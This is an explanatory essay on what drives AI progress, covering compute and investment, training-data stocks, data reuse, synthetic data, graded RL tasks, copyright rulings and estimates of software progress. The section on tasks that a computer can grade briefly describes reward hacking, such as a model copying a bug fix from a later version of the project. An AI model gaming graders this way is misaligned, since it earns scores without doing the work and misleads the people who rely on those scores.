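AI share prices could collapse while models kept improving, although people often treat the bursting of a bubble as the end of AI progress. Early signs of this appeared in autumn 2026, when some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, and the company released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Britain's railway network kept growing after 1847, as did internet traffic after 2001, even though shareholders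 in both industries lost fortunes.

A crash would still affect the models, but with a delay. Most data centres under construction would open, partly because the contracts leave little choice. By one earlier tally, Anthropic had commitments of $518 billion over a decade, and Reuters reported that it would have to pay about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity. Chips already in place would keep running, and if one developer went bankrupt, compute would become cheaper for the others. Compute would grow more slowly one to two years later, as in the calculation above, because the data centres due to open then would never have been ordered. Progress would then slow by an amount that depends on how much of it comes from compute.

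Financial pressure could slow the search for new methods even while a developer's supply of chips is still growing. In early December, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months, according to Bloomberg's account of an internal memo, relayed by NTV. He cited the closer scrutiny that a public company faces. New methods often take longer than six months to pay off.

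The opposite is just as possible. Models could stop improving while investors stayed optimistic and capital spending kept rising, at least until customers noticed. OpenAI's flat sales after GPT-6.2 suggest that customers notice within a couple of months.

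## Whether there is enough training data

More chips help only if a model has enough material to learn from. In 2024, researchers forecast that developers would run out of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Disclosed training sets are still much smaller than the total supply of that text, and they have grown more slowly since 2024 than the forecast assumed. Growth in text is therefore a poor explanation for the faster pace of progress. Tasks that a computer can grade, a newer kind of training material, came into wide use at about the time progress sped up.

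### From labelled photographs to the whole web

Early learning machines had very little data. The earliest in Our World in Data's record, Claude Shannon's maze-running mouse of 1950, learned from 40 data points. ImageNet, which a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li released in 2009, did more than any other collection to change this. The team gathered millions of photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million of these images beat its rivals at recognising objects by a wide margin, which led much of the field to switch to neural networks.

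The cost of human labelling limits how large a collection like ImageNet can become. Pretraining a language model avoids that cost because the next token in the text serves as the label, so any written text can be used. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. According to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, Common Crawl supplied about 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, and more than 60% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 relied on it.

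A raw web page is mostly code, and only 5 to 10 percent of it is plain text. Developers extract the text, delete duplicates and filter out poor writing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that show how much filtering can achieve. Penedo and colleagues built a dataset of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone, and models trained on it were better than those trained on human-curated collections. Marion and colleagues filtered a sample of Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size and then discarded the less promising half. Training on the remaining tenth gave the best results, and adding the rest back was no better than repeating that tenth.

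Developers also choose the proportions of different kinds of text. Meta's mix for Llama 3 was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Smaller developers can reuse text that others have already filtered. About 70% of the training text described in *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a recent model, comes from Nvidia's Nemotron collection.

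Token counts allow only rough comparisons between training sets, because developers split text into tokens differently. Motif 3's training set contains 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers its developers tested.

### How much text exists

Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

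250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range. As a check, the team estimated how much text people upload each year and added up the years. That total is an upper bound because it includes private platforms.

| Source | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
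| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 | None given |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 | None given |

The team concluded from the filtering experiments that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. Epoch AI, where the researchers worked, estimates the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

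The forecast compares this stock with the largest training sets, which had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of how training sets will grow. One continues the historical trend of 2.4 times a year, and the other is based on expected growth in compute. In the median case, the projected training set is as large as the usable stock in 2028, when slow growth will have brought the stock to around 400 trillion tokens.

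The forecast date for "running out" of data is when a single training run uses the whole usable stock of text, so that the next model cannot have much more. Every new model can still learn from the same text.

These dates are later than the team's first estimate, made in 2022, that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) attributes the later dates partly to new techniques that let developers get more out of the text they already had. Further improvements of that kind would move the dates again.

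### How much text a training run needs

A common rule from the Chinchilla experiments sets the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter. Combining D = 20N with C ≈ 6ND gives the amount of text for any amount of compute:

D = √(20C/6)

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 trillion | 420 billion |
| Size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 2 trillion |
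| Twenty times Grok 4 | 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Predicted exhaustion of text | 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Largest run judged feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 816 trillion | 41 trillion |

The amount of text needed for training grows with the square root of compute, so when compute grows fivefold a year, the need for text grows only about 2.2-fold. If training runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, they will reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in spring 2028, which agrees with the median forecast.

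At 10²⁷ FLOP, the Chinchilla constants given earlier imply a need for 178 trillion tokens, compared with 58 trillion under this rule. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has nearly equal exponents, which supports the simpler rule.

In practice, developers depart from the rule, mostly by using more text. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay each time the model answers. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers train a small model on far more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, had nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule prescribes, and the 70-billion version about ten times as many. If the largest models used five times as many tokens per parameter, they would need √5 times as much text for the same compute, and the shortage would arrive about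 a year earlier.

The design of newer models complicates the count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. Each token passes through only 49 billion of those parameters, a design called a mixture of experts. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter, but only 21 per parameter overall. Pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND formula. The rule gives 5.7 trillion tokens for that much compute, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many.

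RL reduces the demand for text, because the model trains on its own attempts and needs no new web text. The figure of 41 trillion tokens for a run the size of Grok 4 is therefore too high if much of that compute went to RL. OpenAI's need for text may have fallen in 2025, since GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

### Where the forecast stands in 2026

No disclosed training set is close to the whole stock. Meta used about 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 in 2023 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. About two years later, DeepSeek used 33 trillion, roughly twice as many as Llama 3, which is growth by a factor of about 1.45 a year. At the forecast's factor of 2.4 a year, the total would have reached 90 trillion.

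| Growth in training text | When a run reaches 400 trillion tokens, starting from 33 trillion in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2.4 times a year (the forecast's historical trend) | 2029 |
| 1.45 times a year (disclosed models since Llama 3) | About 2033 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their training sets, but these may well be larger than DeepSeek's, since their models use far more compute. DeepSeek's total counts tokens processed, which can include repeated or machine-written text. The disclosed models show that a strong model doesn't yet need all the good text on the web, but we can't tell from them how close the leading developers are to the limit.

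High-quality text could become scarce earlier if each token is counted only once. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal between a sixth and two thirds of the 50 to 200 trillion that pass the quality filters. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a study of models with most of their connections removed, assumes that high-quality text has already run out and cites Villalobos and colleagues' work. That goes further than their forecast, which puts 2026 at the early end of its range.

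### Using the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to go through the same text several times. Each pass is called an epoch. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* is about 15. Training for four epochs is then as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. The multiplier rises to about 10.5 at 16 epochs and can never exceed 16. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at five in their forecast, because a larger gain takes many epochs of increasingly wasteful training.

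Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that repeating training data can make a model worse. To simulate a developer with unlimited chips but a fixed amount of text, they trained small models on only 200 million tokens of web pages. With standard settings, a few more epochs helped, but after too many the models did worse on text they had not seen. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot produce this result, because D′ only rises. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier team knew of the discrepancy and excluded most of the runs where it appeared.

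Kim and colleagues greatly improved the results with two changes to the training. They increased weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step and makes memorising harder. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text, then averaged the models' predictions.

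| Method | Best error per token | Fresh text needed for the same result with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 (projected limit) | 2.29 times |
| Stronger weight decay and averaging | 3.17 (projected limit) | 5.17 times |

The limits are extrapolations to infinitely large models and, in the last row, infinitely many of them. The best results Kim and colleagues measured were 2.09 times for a single model and 3.75 times for five models together. They also trained one small model to imitate the averaged output of eight, which preserved 83% of the benefit and took an eighth of the compute to run.

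If the need for text grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency would postpone a shortage by about two years. It is uncertain whether the gain would hold at full scale, because the largest dataset in the main experiments had 1.6 billion tokens and DeepSeek's was about 20,000 times as large.

Kim and colleagues also tried the idea on an existing model with 3 billion parameters. An average of eight versions, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one version trained on 73 billion tokens. But the run on 73 billion tokens used older settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the apparent gain came from better tuning.

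### Pictures, private messages and hired writers

The stock of images and video in the table above is large, but Villalobos and colleagues conclude that it would not prevent a shortage. Demand is growing 2.2 times a year, so doubling the stock postpones the shortage by only about ten months. Adding every image and video to the indexed web would multiply the raw total by about four and postpone the shortage by less than two years, even if a video token were as useful as a text token for training a language model.

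Social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, and using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that any developer could do so. Training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, competing companies hold the data, and the writing is probably worse than web text.

Researchers have also considered paying people to write new text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The four largest spenders now invest more than that in chips and buildings each year, but a dollar buys more compute as chips improve, with no similar gain for typing.

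### Text that models write

Language models could supply almost any amount of machine-written text, which researchers call synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or nearly 50 trillion tokens a year.

The main objection is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that models get worse when each generation learns only from the previous generation's output. Part of the cause is that rare facts drop out by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, neither the successor nor any later model can learn it. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and the text grows more uniform.

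Developers don't have to discard the human text, however. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. In a simple linear model they analysed, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times that of the first generation. Kim and colleagues object that these comparisons did not hold compute or the amount of data equal. The comparisons show that adding synthetic text need not ruin a model, but not that it is as good as new human text.

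Kim and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. They had a model with 300 million parameters write text, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did clearly better than the first and about matched the projected limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size, even though the first model had learned only from the original text. Kim and colleagues think the new model in effect averages what the first model learned with what it learns itself, so it gets more out of the same material.

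Synthetic data can give a model new knowledge if something outside the model checks the data. A proof checker can reject false proofs, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues found less clear evidence that synthetic data helps with ordinary language, where no comparable check exists.

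### Tasks that a computer can grade

RL takes this idea of checking much further. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI, and describe the new training material as tasks and environments. A task is an instruction plus a grader, which is usually automatic. The environment is the setting the model works in, including the actions it can take and their effects.

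For a programming task, the environment may be a copy of a software project with a known bug. The model edits the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. Other environments imitate a spreadsheet program, a travel site or a financial terminal. On the travel site, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and the grader compares its answer with the correct one.

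A good task is neither too easy nor too hard. Common training methods compare many attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. At 0.1%, it falls to 6%. As the model improves, impossible tasks become useful and useful ones become too easy, so a task, unlike a web page, is useful only for a limited time. Developers may discard a task when the model solves it about 70% of the time.

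Graders can also fail by allowing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution in a later version of the same project. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and testing for it takes many rounds of revision.

| Item | Typical price |
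|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, they would cost several million dollars. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks if none of it were spent on the environments themselves.

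Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for reinforcement learning tasks. It assumes that each use of a task takes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, which at $15 per million tokens costs $480, or $2,400 for five uses. Saving a few hundred dollars on a worse task would then waste more money than it saved. Mechanize sells such tasks, and $15 is closer to what customers pay than to what a developer spends running its own model. If the developer's cost is 15% of that price, in line with Anthropic's margin in 2026, five uses cost about $360. A cheap task can still waste compute at that cost, but a price of several thousand dollars is harder to justify.

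Mathematics and programming came first because their tasks are easy to produce and grade. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no environment, and many software projects come with tests. Legal advice or a marketing plan has no known answer or test, so a person, or another model with a list of criteria, must grade it, and both are easier to fool. Even in programming, a test shows whether code works but not whether it is well designed. One supplier told Barber and Denain that skill at mathematics tasks carries over less well to other work, and demand has been shifting towards office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

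### Permission to use the data

Some existing text may be off limits. Site owners can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, though crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a widely used Common Crawl dataset. Within a year, new restrictions covered about 5% of its tokens, but more than a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites. The restrictions therefore affect the quality of the available text more than the quantity. Sites can also block models that need to practise on them during RL. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shop and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping tool.

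Some owners of text and other data sell AI developers access to it. According to press reports in 2024, Google's licence for posts on the forum Reddit was worth about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with the newspaper group News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years. Whether developers need such licences in the United States depends on fair use, an exception to copyright. To decide whether a use is fair, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

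The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes two rulings for AI developers by California judges in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use but did not excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay.

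Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. At about $3,000 per work, the settlement covers about 500,000 works. If an average book has 100,000 words, these works contain about 67 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used. At the same price per token, 33 trillion tokens would cost about $740 billion. Piracy settlements are not licence fees, and most web pages would sell for far less than a book, but developers could not afford to pay for all their text at that rate.

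On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against an AI developer in the first appellate decision on AI training and fair use. The developer, ROSS Intelligence, had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. The National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains that a contractor wrote ROSS's training questions using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court held that ROSS's use of 2,243 protected headnotes was not fair use, because its tool served the same purpose as Westlaw and ROSS could have used the court opinions, which are free.

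The decision does not settle the question for chatbots. The court pointed out that ROSS's tool, unlike a chatbot, found existing passages and wrote nothing new, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*. The court's treatment of lost licence fees is the part most likely to matter for language models. It counted damage to a developing market for training data as a harm, which both California judges had refused to do, according to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Chhabria considered the argument circular because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the law already requires one.

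In New York, news publishers and others are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court on 4 September 2026 to declare that pretraining on news articles is fair use, and The Rio Times had found no ruling by 5 November. If OpenAI loses, developers will probably have to pay for more of the best training text or do without it. That would favour the richest companies and make training tasks and synthetic data more valuable, because developers can produce these themselves.

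### Cause, condition or limit

The amount of text did not cause the faster progress since 2024. Our World in Data estimates that language-model training sets have grown threefold a year since 2010, so they were already growing quickly long before progress sped up, and the disclosed sets have grown more slowly since then. The progress still depended on digitised text, because without it developers would have had no base models capable of learning to reason.

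Graded tasks are a more plausible cause. Barber and Denain trace their current use to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and o1-preview came out when the measured pace changed. The largest gains are also in the two fields where such tasks are most plentiful. But many of the problems had existed long before then, since textbooks had included mathematics exercises with answers for generations and programmers had written tests for decades. What had changed by 2024 was probably that base models could solve enough of them for RL to work, and that developers had learned how to use the results. The gain depended on tasks, RL compute and capable base models together, so no share of it can be attributed to the tasks alone.

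Better text selection may also have contributed. Epoch AI argues that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and that improved data are probably a better explanation than new algorithms that help only at larger scale, though it doubts that the numbers fully add up. Gains from better data count as software progress, so they overlap with the contribution of better methods.

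A shortage of good tasks now seems to limit progress more than a shortage of text. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part of their work was producing more tasks without losing quality. Suppliers have a commercial reason to call their product scarce, but researchers at AI developers described the same difficulty. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed is about 2.5% of its annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at close to $40 billion. The interviewees could find experts fairly easily, but had more trouble supervising them, checking each task, and making sure the experts had not simply asked a language model to write it.

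## How much of the progress each driver explains

Larger training runs probably account for about half of AI's long-run progress, and better methods and data for the rest. This split is very uncertain, because estimates of software progress (the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability) range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. Growth in training compute also doesn't explain why progress sped up in 2024, since compute was growing just as fast before then. The best candidate for the cause is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers.

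### Effective compute

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by getting more out of the same amount. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = A × C

C is training compute. A measures how good the methods and data are compared with those of a reference year. If A is 3, a training run achieves what would have taken three times as much compute in the reference year.

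The growth factors of A and C multiply, so their logarithms add, and each driver's share is its part of that sum. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, the share of compute is:

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 ≈ 59%

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, compute's share of the progress falls to 1.61/3.91, or 41%. Logarithms are the right scale as long as each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points to a capability index.

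Capital contributes through higher spending, which accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute. Cheaper computation accounts for the rest. With threefold software progress, spending accounts for about 45% of all growth, cheaper computation for 14% and software for 41%. With tenfold software progress, the figures are 31%, 10% and 59%. Training text is not counted separately. More text raises compute (C), because every token takes compute to process, while better text raises the software term (A).

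### Software progress in released models

Nobody can observe A directly, so most researchers infer it from the release dates, training compute and test results of existing models. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who covered the years 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced the number of parameters and the number of tokens with "effective" quantities that grow over time. For data, the formula is:

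effective data = D × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and g is the rate at which a token becomes more useful. Model size has a similar formula with its own rate. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining error fell about threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good software on a given date. But some have better methods, and if those developers also use more compute, the fit can attribute gains from software to compute, or the reverse. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

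Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their 2025 work on combining benchmarks. They described a model's capability as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b measures software quality and k measures how much extra compute helps. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the methods and data were nearly constant and mainly compute varied. The average k was 0.168. Calculated for each leading model, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

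The estimate depends heavily on which model generation k comes from. Llama 2 gives fourfold progress a year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold. When extra compute appears to help less, as in Llama 3.1, software accounts for more of the improvement in the formula.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis used a series of score levels on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each level, it identified the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the falling compute. The weighted average across levels was a 57-fold improvement a year, rounded to 60 in the title, and the median was 16-fold.

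The results for single levels range from 2 to 30,000, which shows how little data there is behind each line. One critic, commenting on MIRI's full post, blamed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Without those two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so they explain only part of the high figure. Short gaps between models also distort such lines. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

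"Catch-up" in MIRI's title means how quickly others can reproduce an existing ability. This is easier than reaching it first, because developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model BERT with 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so its efficiency is little evidence of how to build something better than BERT. The sixtyfold figure is therefore much better evidence of how quickly abilities spread than of how quickly the best models improve.

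### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments can separate the effects of software and compute more cleanly, because researchers choose both. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older and newer kinds of language model and trained them with different amounts of compute. They also replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor (an ablation) and measured how much extra compute the model needed.

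Most of the individual improvements tested saved less than half the compute. All of them together made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. The improvements overlap, so multiplying the gains reported for each published advance overstates the total.

Experiments at larger scale showed large gains. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's error falls more steeply as compute grows, so the gap widens.

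Suppose avoidable error falls with compute C as C⁻ᵃ for the old design and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, with b larger than a. The saving in compute is then proportional to C^(1 − a/b). As developers train larger models, this saving rises every year, even without new inventions.

Extrapolated to typical training runs of 2023, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which followed from the Chinchilla work, multiplies that by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by a further 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which grow with scale, account for 88% of its logarithm.

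This means that a measured rate of software progress depends on the baseline and can reflect growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, and that growth comes entirely from compute. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so with that baseline the rate of progress is zero.

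The result is extrapolated from runs that used about 100,000 times less compute than the ones it is supposed to apply to, and the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also improve with more careful tuning, which few people have tried at scale. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the factor of 352.

### How much of software is data

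Gundlach and colleagues held the training text constant in their experiments. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from Dwarkesh Podcast, describes a September 2026 experiment that varied both the text and the model design. The researchers took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year they studied between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the newest text made training 12 times as efficient, and using the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Text accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

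The result is consistent with the importance of the Transformer because the two studies cover different years. The oldest design in the podcast's experiment is GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the comparison begins after the largest change in design.

Training text may matter less for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can train on mediocre text without much harm. Many design improvements also do more to keep very large runs stable than to save compute, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. The newest text and design together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is only a third of the product of 12 and 3.7.

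| Source | Evidence | Software progress per year | Share of compute in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times | 68% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) | 47% |
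| Epoch AI | Informal best guess, all training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 41% |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 37% or 28% |

The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. The ranges are not comparable because some are 95% intervals, the range for combined benchmarks spans different model families, and Epoch AI's is a subjective 80% interval.

Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at three to four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three of them and questions whether they agree on anything. One measures the compute needed for training, another is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the price of running a model after allowing for cheaper hardware. A method can reduce the compute needed for training without reducing the price of running the finished model,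 or the reverse, so similar figures for the two don't necessarily confirm each other.

Serious estimates support a figure of anywhere from about 40% to 70% for compute's share of progress in the best models, while 10% or 90% would be hard to defend. The estimates near the top of that range leave out much of what developers have done since 2024.

### Research as a production process

Economists have another way to divide the credit, which includes the researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat AI research like the output of a factory:

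Y = Z × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is output, such as the number of AI papers or patents, or benchmark performance. K is the stock of computing power in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists, and Z is research productivity. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Increasing the number of computer scientists by 10% raises output by about 8%, while increasing computing power by 10% raises it by about 2%.

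Douglas and Verstyuk nevertheless conclude that Moore's law is the dominant driver. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the price of computation has fallen at a similar pace. Each doubling of computing power multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so five doublings double output. That takes about ten years, which is how long the numbers of AI papers and patents have taken to double. Computing power has had a large effect despite its small exponent because it grew much faster than any other input.

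Benchmarks fit less well, since the performance measures that Douglas and Verstyuk examined double about every 2.5 to 3 years. For compute alone to produce that growth, it would have to double every six or seven months, which is too fast for Moore's law but close to the growth of training compute since 2010. The paper counts all computing power in the country and assumes that AI uses a constant share, which Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge is doubtful. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

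The exponent of 0.2 doesn't come from AI data either. In US research and development services, about 80% of the value created goes to employees, and in standard theory that share is the exponent for labour. AI developers now spend differently. Anthropic's research compute cost more in the first half of 2026 than its staff and all other expenses combined. By the same reasoning, the exponent for compute would be above one half. The paper is good evidence that cheap computation made decades of AI research possible, but much weaker evidence about what limits a leading developer today.

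### Why the shares are hard to separate

Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data, because compute and methods make each other more valuable. Suppose that training compute grows 1,000-fold while a new method spreads, and that the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 at the old scale and 80 at the new one. Relative to the old method, effective compute has grown 80,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the method gets 39% of the credit if the growth in compute is counted first, since the method then multiplies the result by 80, but only 18% if the method is counted first and multiplies it by 8. The history is the same in both cases, so it can't show which order is correct.

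Compute, text, staff and research budgets also rose together year after year, so a statistical model can attribute more of the progress to one input and less to another without fitting past data any worse. Their effects are hard to separate without cases in which only one input changed, and nobody trained an LSTM with GPT-4's compute or gave researchers in 2023 a 2013 budget.

The share of progress attributed to software also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an earlier study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold. Software looks unimportant when the target is easy, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute, but appears to explain nearly everything when the target is so hard that the old method would need almost unlimited compute.

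Money buys all of these inputs, including the researchers and experiments behind better software. A comment on the essay *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever methods would never have appeared if computation had stayed expensive, because people find them by trial and error. If that is right, a software share of 50% does not mean that half of progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

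### The change that 2024 requires

The equation from Ho and colleagues also gives the size of the software change needed to explain the faster pace. The calculation below uses their slopes of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. It assumes that training compute grew fivefold a year in both periods and that the value of extra compute, k, stayed the same.

| Source of k | Share of compute before the break | Share of compute after | Software progress before | Software progress after |
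|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (0.18) | 82% | 42% | 1.4 times a year | 9 times a year |
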